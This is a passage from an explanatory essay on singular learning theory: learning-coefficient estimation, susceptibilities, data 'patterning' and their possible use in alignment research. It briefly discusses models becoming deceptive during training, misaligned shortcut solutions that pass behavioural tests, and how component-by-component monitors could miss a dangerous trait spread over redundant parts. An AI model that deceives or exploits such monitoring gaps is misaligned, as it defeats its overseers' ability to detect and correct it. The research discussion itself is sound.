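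A sharper proof could probably remove this restriction. The published proof treats all curvature as pushing the chains apart, but upward curvature pulls them together. If the loss is twice differentiable, the region is convex and the steps are small, the proof needs a limit only on downward curvature, and that limit can replace $M$ in the bound. A large positive eigenvalue like the ResNet's would then not be a problem for the bound at the Pythia settings. The estimates would still depend on the spring. With $\gamma/(n\beta)=30$, a direction contributes more than $\frac14$ only if its curvature is above 30.

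### Inverse temperature as resolution

Because $\beta$ multiplies the bound, raising it weakens the guarantee unless $A$ and $B$ shrink to match. They shrink if the cutoff moves down to weaker modes, since the effective distribution is then closer to the original. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature $\beta$ controls the resolution of the measurement. At low $\beta$ the estimate reflects only coarse patterns, and rarer pairs of tokens begin to affect it as $\beta$ rises.

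Urdshals and colleagues say that Chen and Murfet proved this, but the theorem only puts an upper limit on how much weak modes can affect the estimate. The actual effect need not rise when the limit does.

The formula for a quadratic loss gives more direct support. If a parameter matters for only one pair of tokens, its curvature is proportional to that pair's probability, because the loss weights each pair by its probability. With the same spring, a parameter for a pair that is a hundred times rarer contributes the same amount to the estimate only when the inverse temperature is a hundred times higher.

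Measurements on Pythia-1B are consistent with this account. Ji and colleagues computed the curvature of the model's attention heads and other components and used it to calculate the quadratic part of the estimate at many temperatures. They found no gap in the spectrum separating directions the data constrain from those they leave free. As the ratio $n\beta/\gamma$ rose from $10^4$ to $10^6$ in their units, the calculated estimate grew about sixteenfold, with no sign of levelling off. At practical settings, a language model may therefore have no single value of the estimate, because the value changes with the resolution.

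Choosing a resolution involves a trade-off. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a higher $n\beta$ keeps the sampler closer to the trained parameters and reduces bias, but it also makes the sampler move less and the estimates noisier. If $n\beta$ is too low, the sampler may cross into the neighbourhood of another solution.

### Does this explain the puzzle about minima?

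Chen and Murfet say they do not completely resolve the puzzle. They argue that if the effective loss covers only the patterns the model has learned, the trained parameters are more likely to be at a minimum of that loss than of the full loss. They do not show that the parameters are at such a minimum.

The theorem's conditions limit when this explanation can work. Gradient-insensitivity requires the gradients of the two losses to differ by less than $A$ everywhere in the region, including at the trained parameters. If the effective loss has zero gradient there, the gradient of the full loss must be smaller than $A$. Truncation can therefore remove only a small gradient, and a larger one would require a larger $A$, which weakens the theorem. One could test the explanation by computing both gradients at a trained checkpoint and checking whether the effective loss has a much smaller one, but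 the paper has no such measurement.

Even without modes, the spring may explain much of the stability. Suppose the loss still has a slope $g$ at the trained parameters and little curvature in that direction. The draws then drift downhill by an average of $n\beta g/\gamma$, which lowers the estimate by $(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$. At the Pythia-6.9B settings this reduction is $g^2/3$, so a slope of 1 lowers the estimate by only about 0.3. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models, so an error of this size would be hard to notice. Positive, steady estimates are therefore weak evidence for the explanation by modes, though this calculation doesn't rule it out.

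### How accurate are the estimates?

The theorem compares two runs of the same sampler, so it cannot show that either run gives the right answer. There is no general proof that the sampler does so for neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the known convergence results for SGLD assume limits on how fast the gradient grows far from the origin. Deep linear networks with two or more layers violate these limits because their loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher. An earlier theorem shows that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Local sampling still often works in practice, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the reason as an open problem.

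The researchers tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which they could calculate the exact coefficient. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest coefficient among a network's solutions, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of the particular solution being measured. Plain SGLD could get the average right, but only at step sizes where many runs diverged. It was accurate at typical solutions and gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each parameter, did best overall. It worked over a wider range of step sizes and failed obviously when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong number. It still gave values that were too high at typical solutions, which the researchers could test only in networks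 of up to about 10,000 parameters.

Few other exact values are known. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the coefficient exactly for any polynomial loss in two parameters. The algorithm is useful for checking samplers, but transformers have far more than two parameters.

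Learning coefficient estimates for language models look too small. Urdshals and colleagues list this as a serious problem, since their estimates are only in the hundreds for models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The strong spring is one likely cause. Their temperature is also far from the theoretical one. With a million data points, Watanabe's choice of $\beta=1/\log n$ would make $n\beta$ about 72,000, but they used 30. They could not get stable estimates at the theoretical temperature, and they acknowledge that their results depend on the temperature they chose.

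As an independent check, they compared the estimates with how far each model could be compressed, rounding its weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, the number of values a model needed grew almost linearly with its estimated LLC ($R^2 = 0.98$). This is good evidence that the estimate measures something real about the model, but weaker evidence that it measures the learning coefficient, because the estimate and the number of values both rise during training, and because a loss with more total curvature is also more sensitive to rounding.

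When Ji and colleagues sampled one component of Pythia-1B at a time, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. Pulling the weights back toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this left a distribution that hardly depended on the loss. The chains also had not settled after the warm-up, as the loss was still rising in about 90% of cases.

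Comparisons between estimates are more reliable than their absolute values. When Ji and colleagues averaged over only the later draws rather than all of them, the typical estimate nearly doubled, but the ranking of the components barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. Urdshals and colleagues also compare only checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, assuming that the effect of temperature does not distort changes over training.

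## What can this work offer AI alignment?

Chen's two papers say little about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. The 2023 paper cites AI safety as a motivation and the 2025 paper mentions possible applications to interpretability and safety, but neither tests an application. Most of the case for the work's relevance to alignment comes from Murfet and colleagues at Timaeus. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet said that Chen, a PhD student, was doing some work on jet schemes, a more intuitive way to describe singularities. Murfet expected this geometry to help explain which structures in a network survive a change in the data.

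### Watching structure form

In 2023, the founders of developmental interpretability proposed how it could help alignment. If capabilities and values form in stages, researchers could detect each stage, inspect what had changed, and stop training if, for example, the model was becoming deceptive. Between transitions a model changes slowly, so people who test it regularly can guess where it is heading. Those guesses fail at a transition, which is when a warning is most useful. The founders assumed only that enough of what a network learns appears through transitions to make them a good unit of study, not that all of it does.

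Murfet told AXRP that when first asked whether SLT could help with alignment, the answer had been no. Murfet's main argument now is about data.

### From data to generalisation

Developers align today's models mostly by shaping what they train on, for example by fine-tuning on chosen examples or rewarding answers people prefer. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that this control is indirect. Data shapes the geometry of the loss, the geometry shapes the structure that forms inside the model, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Two models can have the same training loss and still compute their answers differently. Behavioural tests cover only the situations testers think of, so passing them doesn't show which of the two a developer has.

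The free energy formula adds a more specific worry. Suppose that the aligned solution is complex and that a simpler shortcut matches it except in rare cases. If the aligned solution's loss is lower by $\Delta\ell$ and its learning coefficient is higher by $\Delta\lambda$, the posterior prefers the shortcut as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell},$$

ignoring lower-order terms. The rarer the cases, the smaller $\Delta\ell$ is. With $\Delta\lambda = 100$ and $\Delta\ell$ of one millionth, the shortcut keeps the greater posterior weight until $n$ reaches about 2.1 billion. A dataset can therefore specify the right behaviour exactly and still produce the wrong one. If the two solutions never differ on the training data, $\Delta\ell$ is zero and more data of the same kind never helps.

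Murfet and coauthors also worry that models learn some patterns more deeply than others. A model may encode arithmetic robustly because arithmetic explains many observations, while a preference added by fine-tuning may be shallow and break when the data changes. In support, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite findings that further training easily undoes safety fine-tuning.

All this assumes that SGD tends to find solutions where the posterior concentrates, which the paper acknowledges is not always true. The paper's best supporting case is a set of small transformers that first approached a generalising solution with a low estimated LLC and later settled on a memorising one with a higher LLC. The toy model of superposition is a counterexample, because where the posterior concentrated did not predict where SGD went.

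SLT corrects an older argument, made by some alignment researchers, that training favours goals with short descriptions, possibly including deceptive ones. Murfet pointed out on the AXRP podcast that the learning coefficient doesn't measure length. In a Turing-machine setting, a longer program that tolerates errors can have a lower coefficient than a short, fragile one. This weakens the inference that shorter solutions are more likely, but it doesn't establish whether deceptive solutions are more or less likely than people had thought.

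### Measuring the response to data

To use any of this, researchers have to connect particular patterns in the data to particular parts of a network. Garrett Baker, Murfet and others introduced susceptibilities for this purpose. Take a component $C$, such as an attention head, and draw weights from the posterior near the trained model. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in loss when only $C$'s weights move, and let $\ell_{xy}$ be the loss on one token $y$ after context $x$. The susceptibility is

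$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right].$$

The covariance comes from differentiating the average of $\phi_C$ with respect to a small shift in the data towards the pair $xy$. That shift adds a little of $\ell_{xy}$ to the exponent of the posterior, which lowers the probability of weights that predict $y$ badly. A negative susceptibility means that changes to $C$ that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more. Shifting the data towards this token would then constrain $C$ more tightly.

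Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, one per attention head of Pythia-14M. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out. This gave 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that open sentences, the exponent 2, and "thus" and "therefore". The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of them matched features found in Pythia-70M by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many rarely active features. The overlap is good evidence that the clusters are not an artefact of one method, although both methods may just be finding regularities that are easy to find.

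The paper uses Chen and Murfet's modes to explain why clusters form:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi.$$

Here $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much a pair of modes accounts for $y$ following $x$, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. But the equation is only a change of coordinates and would hold for any complete set of patterns. A model whose responses were concentrated on a few strong modes would be evidence for modes in particular. Gordon and colleagues offer modes as a candidate explanation. They cannot check for this concentration directly, because computing the modes of real text requires the full distribution of continuations.

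### Choosing data to get a structure

*Patterning* runs the calculation in reverse, from a desired change in a network to the change in training data that produces it. If $d\mu$ is a small change in the network's measured properties and $dh$ a small change in the weights on the training data, then $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, where $\chi$ is the susceptibility matrix. The smallest suitable change in the data is then $dh=\chi^\dagger d\mu$, where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$.

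George Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. The second principal component of its susceptibilities picked out tokens that continue a phrase seen earlier in the text. They multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost never formed when the multiplier was 0. They formed sooner and copied more strongly when it was 2 or 4, and models trained at 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This shows the method can find the relevant data without labels. But the experiment is a weak test of the method's advantage, since anyone who knows what an induction circuit does could have chosen much the same tokens.

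Their second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training set left out strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the training strings that most affected the LLC of one solution relative to the other, generated more strings like them, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

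| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Low accuracy means that the models counted. Both changes moved the models in the predicted direction, even though the two rules agree on every added string. The first change also worked for the predicted reason, as it raised the LLC of nesting solutions and left the LLC of counting solutions almost unchanged. The second was meant to raise the LLC of counting solutions, but it lowered the LLC of all solutions, especially nesting ones. *Patterning* suggests that the added data may have been too large a change for a formula that assumes small changes.

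These results are some of the better evidence that SGD can also favor solutions favored by the posterior. But they can also be explained without the posterior. The "almost equal" strings are hard to classify by counting because they are off by only one pair of brackets, but they often close brackets that were never opened, so bad nesting is easy to spot. Training on many such strings may teach the model to check nesting.

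### A comparison with a known circuit

The geometry of the loss can warn of new capabilities only if it changes when and where a mechanism forms. Ji and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B, using a mechanism they had identified separately by intervening on the model. They switched off each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn, then used further tests to assign 26 of them to a circuit that completes nested brackets. Removing the directions that carried the record of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it near 60%.

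They then measured each component's total curvature at all 154 released checkpoints. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in curvature tracked changes in the effect of switching the component off, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But when they replaced a component's own effect with that of the typical component, the correlation was still 0.50. Most of the signal is therefore a trend across the whole model and is little help in identifying which part is changing.

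The LLC added almost no information beyond curvature as long as the sampled weights left the model's predictions intact. At one representative setting, the terms beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate. At high inverse temperature, the estimate can still summarise curvature differently, by counting the constrained directions instead of adding up how steep they are. This count was more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the causal growth of the 26 circuit components (0.09), because they grew mainly along directions that were already constrained.

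The standard sampler picks up more than curvature because it moves the weights far enough to change the predictions. This helped in one case, where its estimates, unlike any local measure, tracked how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket (0.46). Otherwise the extra signal was another model-wide trend that didn't identify a component's role.

Redundancy is another problem for monitoring. The eight heads in the first layer can stand in for one another, and their summed curvature followed the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight (0.03). A monitor that checks components one at a time could miss a dangerous trait spread over interchangeable parts. These results come from one model and one artificial task, and they may not carry over even to ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the LLC's correlation with causal effect was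 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on natural bracket contexts.

### Does SLT explain generalisation?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that it does not. A low learning coefficient means that a solution is simple for a particular model, and that need not match what people consider simple. Skalse's example was a model with 15 parameters,

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15},$$

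fitted to the single point $(1,1)$. The constant function $f(x)=1$ looks like the simplest fit, but according to Skalse $x^4$ has the lowest coefficient.

The example doesn't quite work. With one data point and squared error, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Because $\theta_1$ enters that sum by itself, the solutions form a smooth surface and all have $\lambda=\frac12$. With enough different inputs to determine the polynomial, $1$ and $x^4$ both have $\lambda=\frac52$, and $x^4$ has an advantage only in the smaller $\log\log n$ term. The general point still holds, since the model that Lau and colleagues built to favour a random lookup table over the identity function is a correct example of it.

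Murfet replied that SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but did not answer the separate question of why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse accepted this as a fair statement of the criticism. Murfet added that SLT's value at that point lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it might help there, and did not consider the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning a serious problem.

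Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned behaviour to be complex in the everyday sense, because human values involve many rules and exceptions. The free energy formula instead uses complexity relative to the network, so the argument about shortcuts requires the two kinds of complexity to agree at least roughly. Skalse thinks they probably do in neural networks, but SLT does not prove it.

Another objection is that the asymptotic formula describes the limit of infinite data. According to the online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, its errors at finite data can be very large in models with many parameters. Pythia-1B's curvatures show no clear division between constrained and free directions, which is some reason to take this objection seriously.

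### Are there jumps to detect?

Researchers often call any sudden improvement a phase transition. A Bayesian transition can produce an S-shaped curve, as the toy model's gradual switch from pentagon to hexagon showed, but so can many other processes, so the shape alone is not evidence for SLT. The theory can predict where a switch should occur, but only between two known solutions, and researchers rarely know the solutions in a language model.

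Some jumps come from the choice of measure. If a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, raising its accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from 11% to 60%. Others come from adding up gradual changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and only their combined effect was sharp. It also cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations, so not every jump is an artefact.

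Gradual change inside a network can even help a monitor. In grokking, the circuit that generalises grows throughout the plateau, before test accuracy jumps. But researchers had to analyse the finished circuit before they worked out how to measure that growth. Barez and colleagues find the same weakness in the evidence for the LLC. After training, researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events, but they have not yet used it to predict a transition.

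It is also unclear whether dangerous traits develop in distinct stages. Deceptiveness might develop from many small changes, or reuse structures that formed earlier for harmless reasons. Even a sharp change might be too small to show in the LLC of a whole model. Measuring the LLC on selected data could make it more sensitive, but selecting the data requires knowing roughly what to look for, and much of the method's appeal is that it can be used without that knowledge.

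### Is the theory necessary, and could it do harm?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue against trying to align models by experiment alone, using the example of steam engines, which engineers first built by trial and error but could not run safely at extreme pressures without thermodynamics. The comparison supports having some theory, but not SLT in particular. Simple methods also work at a scale that patterning has not reached. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering can remove proxies for biohazardous knowledge. But filtering requires someone to recognise the unwanted material, so it would not help in the bracket task, where every training example fits both rules.

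A better theory of learning might also speed up capabilities. Murfet told AXRP that the risk depends on what limits progress. If AI can reach dangerous levels through scale and ordinary engineering, a little more theory makes little difference. If progress stalls for lack of a theoretical insight, SLT might supply it, and Murfet would then reconsider the trade-off. Murfet guessed that capabilities had needed almost no theory and that alignment might need a good deal. Patterning makes the concern more concrete, because the induction circuit it strengthened is itself a capability, and the same equation applies whether the target is a safer model or a more capable one.
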